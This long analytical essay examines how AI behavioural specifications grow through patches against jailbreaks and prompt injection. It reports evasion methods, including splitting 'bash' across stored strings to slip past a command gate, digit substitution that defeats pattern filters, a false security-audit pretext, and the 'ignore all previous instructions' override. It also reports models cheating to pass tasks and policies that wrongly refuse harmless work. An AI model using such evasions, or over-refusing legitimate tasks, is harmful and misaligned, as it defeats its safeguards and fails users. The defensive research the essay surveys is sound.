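| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Technical details of the message format | Teenagers' developmental needs |
| August 2026 | A section on capabilities and limits; guidance on false premises and on how to relate to teenagers | Guidance for models that predate reasoning | Clarity; outdated guidance |

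OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so there may be other small releases.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) grew very unevenly. The February version had 179,997 characters, counting all the text on the page, including headings and sample conversations. The April version was only 300 characters longer, but the October version had 239,941. At about six characters per word, the text grew from roughly 30,000 words to 40,000, or by 33%, in the six and a half months between April and October. At its long-run growth rate of 3% a year, the US tax code would take almost ten years to grow that much.

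The October total includes the changes made in September, so it doesn't show which release added more. A summary of OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) describes a 100-page document in March 2026. That fits the October count, but the figure is too round to show whether the text was still growing.

The small April release fixed an error that an earlier edit had introduced. The February version gave two reasons why a model might pursue the wrong goal: it could misunderstand the task, or a third party could mislead it. It left out the possibility that the model's own goals were wrong. When a reader asked about this, Jason Wolfe, who works on the Model Spec at OpenAI, replied that someone had dropped the word "misalignment" by mistake during copy editing. The April version restored the word. Neither the error nor its correction would noticeably change a word count.

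### Changes to who can override a rule

Until September 2025, the hard rules in the Model Spec had the same authority as system messages, which are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation, often without users seeing them. When two instructions have equal authority, the later one takes precedence, so the text, read literally, allowed a system message to override a hard rule. A commentator on the February version had objected to this. In September, OpenAI moved the hard rules to a new top level called root, which no message can override, and put system messages one level below.

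This is the clearest case in the record of OpenAI closing a loophole in the wording. But only OpenAI can write system messages, so an ordinary attacker could not have used the loophole directly. The new arrangement also had the practical purpose of letting system-level rules vary with the product or the user's age. In the December version, for example, a system message can tell the model that a conversation falls under the principles for teenagers.

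Another edit gave attackers slightly more opportunity. In the February and April versions, a model had to ignore instructions in a tool's output, such as a web page, unless a higher-ranking instruction explicitly gave them authority. OpenAI had removed the word "explicitly" by October. It explained that a model may sometimes treat a relevant output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

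Agents need some freedom of this kind. An agent asked to install a program, for example, has to follow the instructions in the program's manual. But the Model Spec also lists malicious instructions hidden in a website as a risk, and a model can check for explicit permission more easily than for implied permission. OpenAI loosened a safeguard to make its products more useful. The edit deleted a single word, so it barely changed the document's length, but it counts against convergence in content because it changed what the rules allowed.

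The October text also allows a model to set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, a reason that was not on the April text's list. The addition is sensible because developers do make mistakes, but a user could now try to convince the model that a restriction is a mistake.

OpenAI has loosened some of its rules on what models may do and tightened others. The February 2025 rewrite loosened limits on sexual content and encouraged models to discuss politically and culturally sensitive questions. Later releases tightened the rules for teenagers and for people in distress. These changes mostly concerned different users and subjects, so they don't show OpenAI repeatedly reversing itself on the same question. They differ in this way from the detection rules that switched repeatedly between wider coverage and fewer false alarms.

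### How much of the growth came from attacks

From September 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI named 17 separate changes in its release notes, not counting copy edits and unspecified improvements. It did not attribute any of them to a jailbreak. Sorting them by likely cause takes some judgment, but gives roughly this result:

| Likely cause | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits, possibly | 2 | Mistaken or quoted instructions; confidentiality of system and developer messages |
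| Harm to users or public concern | 4 | Delusions and mania; ties to other people; principles for teenagers; how to relate to teenagers |
| New products or abilities | 4 | Limits on an agent's autonomy; side effects; authority of tool outputs; removal of guidance for older models |
| Policy choice | 4 | Commitment on revenue; OpenAI's goals for safe behavior; default personality; style of refusal |
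| Clarification | 3 | Levels of authority; false premises; capabilities and limits |

The two changes in the top row may be responses to attacks, since attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads and users try to extract a chatbot's confidential instructions. OpenAI presents both changes only as clarifications.

Other changes, such as the teenage principles, could go in more than one row. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) bases these principles on how teenagers' developmental needs differ from those of adults. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, describes growing pressure over the effect of chatbots on teenagers, and SQ Magazine reports that the American Psychological Association was among the experts who gave feedback. Public concern and a policy choice probably both contributed.

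The count would also rise if exploits included behavior that follows every written rule but defeats the rules' purpose, even when nobody is attacking the model. For example, a chatbot may do this by encouraging a lonely user to rely on it. Counting all four changes in the second row as patches for such behavior would bring the total to 6 of 17, still a minority.

The number of changes doesn't show how many words each one added. Of the 17 changes, 12 came in September and October, when the text grew by about 10,000 words. The two possible responses to exploits seem unlikely to account for most of that growth, because they are clarifications and would have to be more than five times as long, on average, as the other ten changes. By comparison, a new statement of OpenAI's commitments, called red-line principles, takes up about 300 words, or 3% of the growth.

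So adversarial patching probably explains only a small part of the growth in the published text. The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI chose what to announce, and a company might prefer not to mention that an attack prompted a rule.

### A rule against jailbreaks that stayed the same

The Model Spec has had a rule against common jailbreaks since at least February 2025. Under this rule, which is about 100 words long, the model should not let a lower-ranking message change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. The rule covers commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", moral appeals, logical arguments and attempts to confuse the model into playing another character.

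The wording of this rule is identical in the February and April versions and in an anonymous partial copy of the December version on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers. Although the copy is partial, it is good evidence for the rule's wording because it reproduces the paragraph in full.

This rule therefore converged in length and content over those ten months, but jailbreaks continued, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests. A jailbreak usually gets the model to break the rule rather than revealing a case that the rule failed to forbid, so adding another sentence to the Model Spec may not help. Developers respond by changing the training or the classifiers instead, as Anthropic did when it gave one classifier the whole exchange.

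OpenAI may also put patches in written rules that it doesn't publish. It says that the public version of the Model Spec may not include every detail, and that some system-level rules can come from separate, detailed policies. A rule about a particular jailbreak would fit better in such a policy than in a public document, where attackers could learn from it what OpenAI had noticed. The full set of written rules could therefore be growing in response to attacks even if the Model Spec isn't.

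When a specification is revised often, users can also try to get around its limits by quoting an older, looser version or making one up. In the February and April versions, OpenAI addressed this by telling models to follow the version they were trained on and ignore any other, unless a platform-level instruction said otherwise. The rule also means that several versions can be in force at once, because a model released in March doesn't automatically adopt a text published in April.

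### Rules that move from the text into training

Some rules become unnecessary because newer models behave as required without them. The Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculation questions. By March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. In August it removed outdated guidance for older models that don't reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI did not list the deleted lines in its announcement, but the advice about showing work fits the description.

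Removing such a line shortens the text, but a new model still has to show its work. Training now produces the behavior that the written rule used to require, and a change in training could in principle make the old problem return. Someone who looked only at the document would see a rule disappear and might wrongly conclude that the specification had become simpler.

OpenAI doesn't expect better models to make every rule unnecessary. Some rules make up for limited intelligence, and better models may not need them. Others make up for missing information. A model works only from the conversation, which usually doesn't show who the user is, what the user will do with an answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Greater intelligence may improve the model's guesses, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. Rules that settle a disagreement about values also remain useful, because people need a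 written choice to debate and revise. If OpenAI is right, better models will allow it to delete some rules, but not most.

OpenAI also keeps some rules that a model could derive from general principles. For example, the Model Spec sets a default for whether to explain code or just provide it. OpenAI's reason is that deriving each answer during a conversation would be impractical and would make models less predictable. Such defaults can make the text longer without changing how OpenAI wants models to behave.

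OpenAI deletes text for reasons unrelated to training too. Until at least October 2025, the Model Spec defined several technical fields in each message, such as its recipient and whether the model's turn had ended. In the partial copy of the December version, a message has only a role and content, with a general remark about additional information. The wording is new, so whoever copied the document probably didn't just cut the missing fields. Wolfe mentioned "a few smaller edits and simplifications" in that release, and OpenAI tries to keep implementation details out of the document because they can change while the desired behavior stays the same.

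### Changes that the Model Spec doesn't record

OpenAI announced no update to the Model Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, but it kept changing how its models behaved. OpenAI listed at least five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's faster models in that period:

- In January, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, the standing instructions for a deployed model, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone.
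- In February, it updated the model itself to be more measured and to suit its tone better to the conversation.
- Early in March, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer unnecessary caveats and fewer overly declarative statements.
- Later in March, it reduced phrases that tease the reader, such as "You'll never believe…".
- In May, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullet points.

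The January and February changes may show a patch that began as written instructions and was later trained into the model. OpenAI first changed the instructions, which is quick, and 19 days later changed the model in a way that partly overlapped. But it didn't announce that the February update replaced any of the January instructions. The change from "more conversational" to "more measured" could also mean that the first adjustment went too far.

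The goblin patch would make a clearer test. If the corrected training works, a later model should avoid the habit without the written instruction in Codex. OpenAI could check this by running the same prompts with and without the instruction. If the habit returns without it, the instruction is still needed.

A model can also regress when its written rules stay the same. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the old model, without adding a rule. The update and the rollback both happened between two releases of the Model Spec.

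A published specification can be updated before or after the product changes, so the date of a written rule is an unreliable guide to when a behavior changed. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress more accurately and guide people to help. It added the guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec 24 days later.

A related problem is that changes in the rules can affect OpenAI's measurements of how well its models follow them. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of the previous May. It believed better alignment explained most of the improvement, but acknowledged that policy changes might explain some of it. By March 2026, it had a larger set of tests and again reported broad improvement, along with a small effect from judging older models by newer policies. An older model can fail a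 test because the rule didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. To separate better obedience from changed rules, OpenAI would have to test every model against the same version of the text.

### Explaining the reasons instead of adding rules

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of principles with a specification that explains its reasons and sets a few firm rules. Anthropic was changing how it guides its models' behavior, not patching a particular exploit.

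If the method works, it should reduce the need for patches. A model that understands why a behavior is forbidden can recognize a variant that nobody has listed, much as the shop's general cap blocked store credit before any customer asked for it. But an explanation leaves more to the model's judgment and makes violations harder to identify, which is presumably one reason Anthropic kept some firm rules.

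OpenAI also combines firm rules with reasons, but relies more on written defaults, lists of considerations and sample answers. It compares the Model Spec partly to a constitution and partly to case law, where rulings on particular disputes show how general principles apply. Case law tends to accumulate, but OpenAI includes fairly few examples and tests less common cases outside the document. This is another way the rules OpenAI applies can become more detailed while the published text stays about the same length.

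The two companies' records don't show which approach needs fewer patches. Anthropic's change from principles to reasons is a single rewrite, so it can't establish a trend. OpenAI's largest measured increase came in a period when it was also adding rules for agents. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 and plans to revise it. The revision will be more useful for this comparison if Microsoft states what prompted each edit.

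## What added rules cost, and how specifications are shortened

Whether a developer writes rules or reasons, new text has to be consistent with the existing text. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might conflict. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Someone adding a 101st rule would have to compare it with all hundred to be sure there is no conflict.

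### Conflicts between rules

Most pairs of rules can't conflict because they concern different things. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the February 2026 system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mason divided its 1,490 lines into 56 blocks, which make 1,540 pairs. Filtering for blocks on the same subject left only 100 to 200 pairs to check.

Those pairs produced 21 problems. In 13 of them, the prompt repeated a rule in two or three places with slightly different wording. Four were direct contradictions between a general section, which required the agent to always use its to-do list tool, and the instructions for committing code, which prohibited that tool. Mason infers that different teams wrote these sections, or one team wrote them at different times, and that nobody tested them together. The agent follows one instruction or the other and gives no warning of the conflict.

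Mason judges that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. But automatic checks raise false alarms. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a search for contradictions in the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. The search flagged 28 cases, and a manual check confirmed 16.

Problems may also grow more slowly than the number of pairs. Mason had language models read three companies' prompts and note anything of interest. Claude Code's prompt had five times as many lines as OpenAI's Codex prompt, and so roughly 25 times as many possible pairs of lines, but the models made only about eight times as many comments on it (116 against 15). The comparison is rough because ten models read the longer prompt and two read the shorter one.

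Some conflicts can't be found by comparing the wording of two rules. "Assume best intentions" conflicts with a ban on dangerous information only when someone who may be a researcher asks for something risky. To find such cases, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. The twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

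Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. They used three models as judges, including o3, which was one of the five. They reasoned that if the spec is clear and the answers vary a lot, at least one answer should comply. The judges found that all five answers broke the spec on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

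These percentages are not a count of contradictions, because five models from one company can share a fault unrelated to the specification's text. The requests were also designed to force trade-offs, so contradictions should be rarer in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues did find some contradictions when they read individual cases. In one, the model would have broken a safety rule by answering and the rule to assume good intentions by refusing.

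### How many rules a model can follow

A new rule can make the others harder to follow even if it conflicts with none of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report containing up to 500 required words. The best of 20 models followed only 68% of the instructions when there were 500. Models also tended to favor instructions near the start of the list, so patches that a developer adds at the end may be followed less reliably.

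The limit has risen a lot since then. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes how Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in about May 2026. The 2025 models had begun to miss words when 200 to 300 were required, while the best new ones managed about 2,000 or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when 5,000 were required.

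Rules that require a particular word are easy to follow, though. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) mixed required words with forbidden words, word limits, exact opening and closing text, and set numbers of paragraphs. With 80 or more rules, none of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a response that followed them all.

These results are compatible, because Arize measured the share of rules followed and Eliav measured the share of perfect responses. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *n* with probability *p*^*n*. For 80 rules, that probability is 45% if *p* is 0.99 but under 2% if *p* is 0.95. Each of Eliav's models had 160 tries at 80 rules. The lack of any perfect responses suggests that they followed at most about 95% of the rules, or nearly always broke a few especially hard ones.

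Eliav's rules all applied to every response, which is unusual for a behavioral specification. A rule about selling wine doesn't matter to a customer who wants a mug. A specification with 500 rules may therefore be easier to follow than a prompt with 80, if only a few of the 500 apply to each request. However, an attacker can choose the request and needs the model to break only one rule.

### Damage next to a repair

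Patches can also damage behavior they were not meant to change. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage for repairs to single jailbreaks. The repairs used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity toward refusal while it runs, rather than written rules.

The team collected 400 cases in which open models had given harmful help, then tested four steering methods on four small models, with 50 cases for each model. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless "neighbors", five with the same structure as the harmful request and five that reused its alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. The team also ran MMLU, a general knowledge test. These are some of the results:

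| Model and steering method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | 18% → 59% | 99% → 77% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 |
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AdaSteer | 32% → 77% | 99% → 96% | −11.9 |

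The CAST repair to Llama 8B left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model refused over a quarter of the harmless neighbors. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed these refusals. The AdaSteer repair to Mistral 7B did little damage on the neighbors but caused a large loss of general knowledge, so developers need both tests. The result for Qwen 3B shows that a repair can be fairly precise.

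Written rules can do similar damage, as when the shop's ban on free items blocked a replacement for a broken mug. No one knows how the damage adds up over many repairs, and Canesse and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Merging duplicates and deleting old rules

Merging duplicates is the safest way to shorten a specification, because it can be done without changing what the rules allow. Claude Code's prompt told the agent in three places to read a file before editing it. The three versions agreed, but a later edit to one could have contradicted the others. When duplicates differ slightly in wording, though, someone has to decide which version was intended.

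Deleting obsolete text matters because models may keep following it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents followed outdated instruction files rather than the code, even when they recognized the conflict. Such files mix rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", with descriptions, such as "we use print for progress messages", which anyone can check against the code. The shop's specification could have the same problem. Alongside rules such as "Never sell wine to children", it has the description "we don't sell gift cards", which became false when the shop started selling them.

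It is harder to tell when a rule against an exploit has become obsolete. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. et al., 2026) adds a protective layer to chat models that combines a written safety prompt with 34 text patterns that flag risky requests. Sixteen of the patterns never matched anything in the test data, but some of them may cover attacks that the tests didn't include. Useful patterns can also miss disguised attacks. Simple tricks, such as replacing letters with digits, cut the share of attacks that the layer flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%.

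### A general rule above specific ones

A developer can also write a general rule that covers several specific ones. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, automate this for AI agents without retraining the underlying model. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes one or more policies that state when they apply, what signs to look for and how to respond. The system compares each new policy's name with the names of existing ones. If it finds nothing similar, the policy becomes a separate rule. Otherwise a model chooses one of four operations, shown here with examples from the shop:

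| Operation | What happens to the new policy | Example | Effect on the number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | It becomes part of an existing rule | "No refunds for bad packaging if the customer keeps the goods" joins "no refunds unless the customer returns the goods" | None |
| Promote | It becomes the general rule above an existing one | "Give away at most 20% in total" goes above "one discount per order" | Increases |
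| Group | It joins a family of related rules, and the general rule above them widens if necessary | "No store credit without a reason" joins "one discount per order" | Increases |
| Add | It starts a new family | "No wine for children" | Increases |

Three of the four operations increase the number of rules, and none deletes an existing rule. Specific rules stay in force under the general one, so what Le and colleagues call "consolidation" need not shorten the text. In one test, 11 harmful episodes produced 14 policies.

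For each request, however, the system retrieves only up to three relevant policies, at most two of them from the same family, and adds the general rule above each. The agent therefore reads no more than six policies, even if the library contains hundreds. This limits how many rules the agent must follow at once, but the system can fail to retrieve the rule that matters.

Le and colleagues tested each part of the system against two attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, in which an attacking model revises its prompts based on the agent's responses. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

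| Version | AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that worked | X-Teaming attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Agent sees records of earlier successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| System turns the records into policies | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| System also consolidates the policies | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Consolidation removed 37% of the remaining successes for one attack and 44% for the other, probably because the general rules cover variants that no specific rule mentions. Le and colleagues argue that a longer prompt can't explain the gain, because consolidation condenses the material. But the final version retrieves general rules alongside the specific ones, so the prompt may have been longer as well as better organized.

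Most of the protection came from early updates. In a test with a different agent model, GLM-5.2, the team stopped updating one library after the first 100 harmful goals and let the attacker continue. Over the whole test, 23.4% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 13.4% against the frozen library, and 9.4% against a library that kept evolving, so the frozen library provided about 70% of the evolving library's reduction.

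An evolving library can also acquire bad policies. With the library frozen at the 14 policies from the 11 harmful episodes, the agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. When the system kept learning during those tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. The judge had mistaken some legitimate work for harm, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting policies blocked similar harmless tasks. Freezing a library prevents new mistakes of this kind, but it also prevents the system from adding policies in response to later attacks.

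The number of policies doesn't determine how many harmless prompts a model leaves unanswered. On a different set of such prompts, a library of 40 policies reduced the share the model answered by only 1.6 percentage points, from 97.6% to 96.0%.

### Length caps

Enmo's safety prompt must stay under 6,000 characters, and no update may add more than 500. The system can also delete patterns, but the updates that its automatic loop accepted were all additions. In the first stage of the project, the text that Enmo added to the model's instructions grew from about 1,500 characters to about 2,000, so the 6,000-character cap had no effect.

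An acceptance test did more to limit growth. To pass, an update had to reduce either harmful answers or wrongful refusals. It could not increase harmful answers at all, or wrongful refusals by more than two percentage points. Of eleven distinct proposals in the first stage, five broke the limits on size or wording and four failed this test.

Khan and colleagues also tried replacing the full safety prompt with two sentences whenever a request matched no pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex then gave six harmful replies on tasks it had refused under the full prompt, such as posting a fabricated exposé of a company. The general safety text had evidently been stopping requests that the patterns missed, so a length cap tight enough to force such cuts could have made the system less safe.

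Some of Enmo's added text made it easier to attack. When no pattern matched, the layer sent the model a message that it had found no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task, so an attacker could get extra help by disguising a request. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 4 of 25 disguised harmful tasks with the layer and none without it. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the number rose from 3 to 7 with the layer. After Khan and colleagues reworded the text so that it no longer implied the request was safe, the numbers fell to 0 and 2. The samples are small, and the rewording also made the models refuse more harmless tasks that involved tools.

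### Limits in code

A developer can also take a limit out of the text and build it into the system, as when the ordering system rejected a coupon that the chatbot had no authority to give. HARD, a system that Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, shows that moving rules into code doesn't by itself keep their number small.

HARD uses failures to update a security policy, which the agent reads in ordinary language, and a gate, which blocks any action that matches a pattern on its list. In each round, a model rewrites the whole policy, with instructions to merge rules and aim for the smallest set that explains the failures. For the gate, the model writes only new rules, and the system keeps all the old ones.

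Ruan and colleagues tested the gate and the policy against attacks that spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages. With the gate alone, its list grew from 0 to 97 rules in five rounds. The success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% for the attacks that HARD learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% for held-out attacks, a difference of about two attacks in 83. With the policy alone, 4.8% of held-out attacks succeeded. They count the gate's rules but don't report the policy's length, so it is unclear whether rewriting kept the policy short.

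With both parts in use, 12.1% of held-out attacks succeeded, a worse result than with the policy alone. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the gate handled failures that could have added general principles to the policy. In one attack, the user stored "ba" under one name and "sh" under another, then asked the agent to join them and run the result, which would start a program called bash. No gate rule matched, because the command never contained the word "bash". The agent with both parts ran the command, while the agent with only the policy refused.

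Code enforces HARD's gate, but the gate is still a list of forbidden actions, so it grows as new attacks appear. Removing a permission, such as a shop agent's ability to issue refunds, requires no such list.

Enmo's most effective measure against malicious instructions hidden in documents was also general. It put each document between markers and told the model to treat everything inside them as data. In the last round of tests, this stopped every such attack on all six models, even without the rest of the safety prompt. It is weaker than withholding a permission from the model, because it works only if the model treats the marked text as data.

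### Rules, standards and interpretation

HARD's gate and policy correspond to the legal distinction between rules and standards. "No refund above £200" is a rule, while "no unreasonable refunds" is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains that lawmakers decide a rule's content in advance, while whoever applies a standard has to work out what it requires in each case. Precise rules therefore take more work to write than general standards, but less to apply.

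The better choice then depends on how often people use the provision. If precise refund rules take the shop's owner ten hours longer to write than a standard, but save one minute in judging each request, they save time overall after 600 requests. A popular chatbot handles millions of requests, which favors precise rules for common situations and standards for rare ones. But attackers can make a rare situation common, as tax planners do, so ordinary use is a poor guide to which loopholes matter.

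Models also seem to follow precise rules more reliably than vague ones. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes two studies of an AI agent that helps people reflect. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when told to "avoid long responses" and 2.3 when given a two-sentence limit. Instructions to challenge the user had no effect in either study.

Two attacks on HARD show how general standards and precise rules can each fail. In one, a user asked the agent to list programs that run with administrator rights, which can help someone take over a computer, and called the request a security audit. The written policy, a general standard, made an exception for authorized audits, and the agent accepted the user's claim, which it couldn't check. A precise gate rule blocked the command. In the other attack, a user asked for a software package that would secretly steal passwords. The policy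 stopped this request, but the gate missed it because its pattern matched only when two telltale terms were on the same line.

A short standard may therefore move complexity from the text to its interpretation. Long texts also leave room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues gave their three judges the complete Model Spec and 5,000 responses to assess. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. The three scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a chatbot explained how a bank might assess a loan application, one judge accepted the answer as educational, while another considered it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. The requests were difficult by design, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

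*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) borrows two remedies from law for rules that reasonable interpreters read differently. One is to revise the rule. The other is to keep the rule and give interpreters instructions for reading it, like the conventions judges use for statutes. Both made a panel of interpreters more consistent. But someone has to write and maintain those instructions too, so a specification shortened this way may need a longer guide to go with it.

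## How to test whether a specification is converging

A developer who counts only the words in a specification may conclude that it is converging even though the guide for interpreting it keeps growing. Every other measure can also improve for reasons other than convergence, so a developer needs to use several measures.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
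| New exploits per unit of attack effort | Whether exploits are getting rarer | It also falls when testers get bored or repeat old ideas |
| Cost of the next exploit, in money or hours | What an attacker has to spend | An average over successful attacks leaves out failed ones |
| Share of new exploits that are variants | Whether patches fix the cause of an exploit or only its wording | A high share can also mean that few unrelated exploits are left |
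| Words added and words deleted | Whether the text is still growing | Rules can move into training, classifiers or unpublished policies |
| Reversed edits | Whether the writers keep changing their minds | Some reversals only correct slips, and a reversal in new words is easy to miss |
| Words per case decided correctly | Whether the rules generalize | Many near-identical test cases make it look better |
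| Over-blocking rate | What the patches cost legitimate users | Test requests may be easier than real ones |

The first three indicators depend on what counts as an exploit. When Zhong and colleagues told models to pass tasks by cheating, a judge found that only 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts were cheats, so counting every pass as an exploit would have overstated the total by a third. The developer also has to decide when two exploits are the same kind. If the shop treats unearned refunds and unearned store credit as one kind, the second is a variant of the first. The developer should write down this definition before testing and have two people sort the exploits independently.

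For example, a specification of 4,000 words that decides 800 of 1,000 test cases correctly uses 5 words per correctly decided case. If the next version has 4,500 words and decides 900 correctly, the ratio is still 5, so the rules generalize as well as before even though the text is longer. The test cases have to include legitimate requests as well as attacks.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose testers make 1,000 separate attempts to exploit one version of a specification, and 200 succeed. The successes fall into 30 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of successes, which gives 12/200, or 6%.

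If one of the 200 successes is picked at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the other 199 is 12/200, because only 12 successes were of a kind that appeared once. The next success will be compared with the 200 that testers have already recorded, so the chance that its kind is new is about the same.

The developer can use this figure to predict the success rate after patching. If the patches block all 30 kinds, only new kinds can succeed. Before the patches, 20% of attempts succeeded, and about 6% of further successes would have been of a new kind, so the same attackers should now succeed in about 1.2% of attempts. If a retest finds a 5% success rate, some patches failed or opened new holes, or attackers switched to another exploit when their usual one stopped working.

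The estimate requires successes to be independent draws from an unchanging population. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software that users test before release, and describes two kinds of data that don't qualify. Public bug archives usually list each bug once, however many people encountered it, and if every bug appears once, the estimate is 100%. Archives that cover many releases mix several populations, so the estimate never stabilizes. A log of exploits has the same problems if testers stop reporting exploits they have seen before, or if the developer pools attacks on different versions.

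The estimate is called an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it is often too low for a single set of data. In a simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53% of runs. An estimate based on 12 kinds could easily be wrong by a few percentage points in either direction.

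*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking related estimates by trying them on programs where the right answer is known, and by changing the unit of sampling. A developer could likewise plant known holes in a test copy of the specification, or count by tester instead of by attempt.

### Estimates in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs. He treated each path through the program's code as a species and each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught. In one test, a popular fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on a library that reads images. These are the figures from the first day:

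| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that only one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL was finding paths quickly after 12 hours and had nearly stopped after 24, but the last row suggests the opposite. Böhme found that estimates based on the time since the last discovery could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. Stopping after three failures in a row relies on the same kind of evidence, and the hacker-fixer loop labeled weak verifiers robust under such a rule.

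Böhme also estimated the number of paths AFL had not yet found as approximately *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably almost a fifth too high. In the example with 30 kinds of exploit, if six kinds had appeared exactly twice, the formula would give 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 kinds still to find. Together they would account for only about 6% of successes.

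### Attackers who adapt

AFL adapts as it runs, because it keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them further. Böhme's first tests found the estimates fairly accurate anyway. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapts. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer adapts, so an engineer who trusts the estimate may stop too early, when reaching the intended level of risk could take orders of magnitude longer.

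Estimators that correct for adaptation can still be far off. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzers on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of a new discovery by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two typically overestimated it by a factor of 30 to 70, and the better of these was Lee and Böhme's own improved estimator.

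They also show how several discoveries made in the same run distort the estimate. In their example, a program's first run reaches 23 parts of the code. The usual calculation divides the 23 parts seen exactly once by the one run, giving 23/1, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such part, which gives 1/1. Similarly, if a single conversation with a chatbot reveals nine new tricks, the developer should count one conversation, not nine discoveries.

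People and AI models that attack a specification adapt too, and they can learn from published jailbreaks and their own attempts. The 6% therefore applies only to one version of the rules and one group of attackers at one time. A developer can make the estimate more trustworthy by running many short attack sessions that share no information, but the estimate still will not predict what a determined attacker finds after a week.

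### The rising cost of new discoveries

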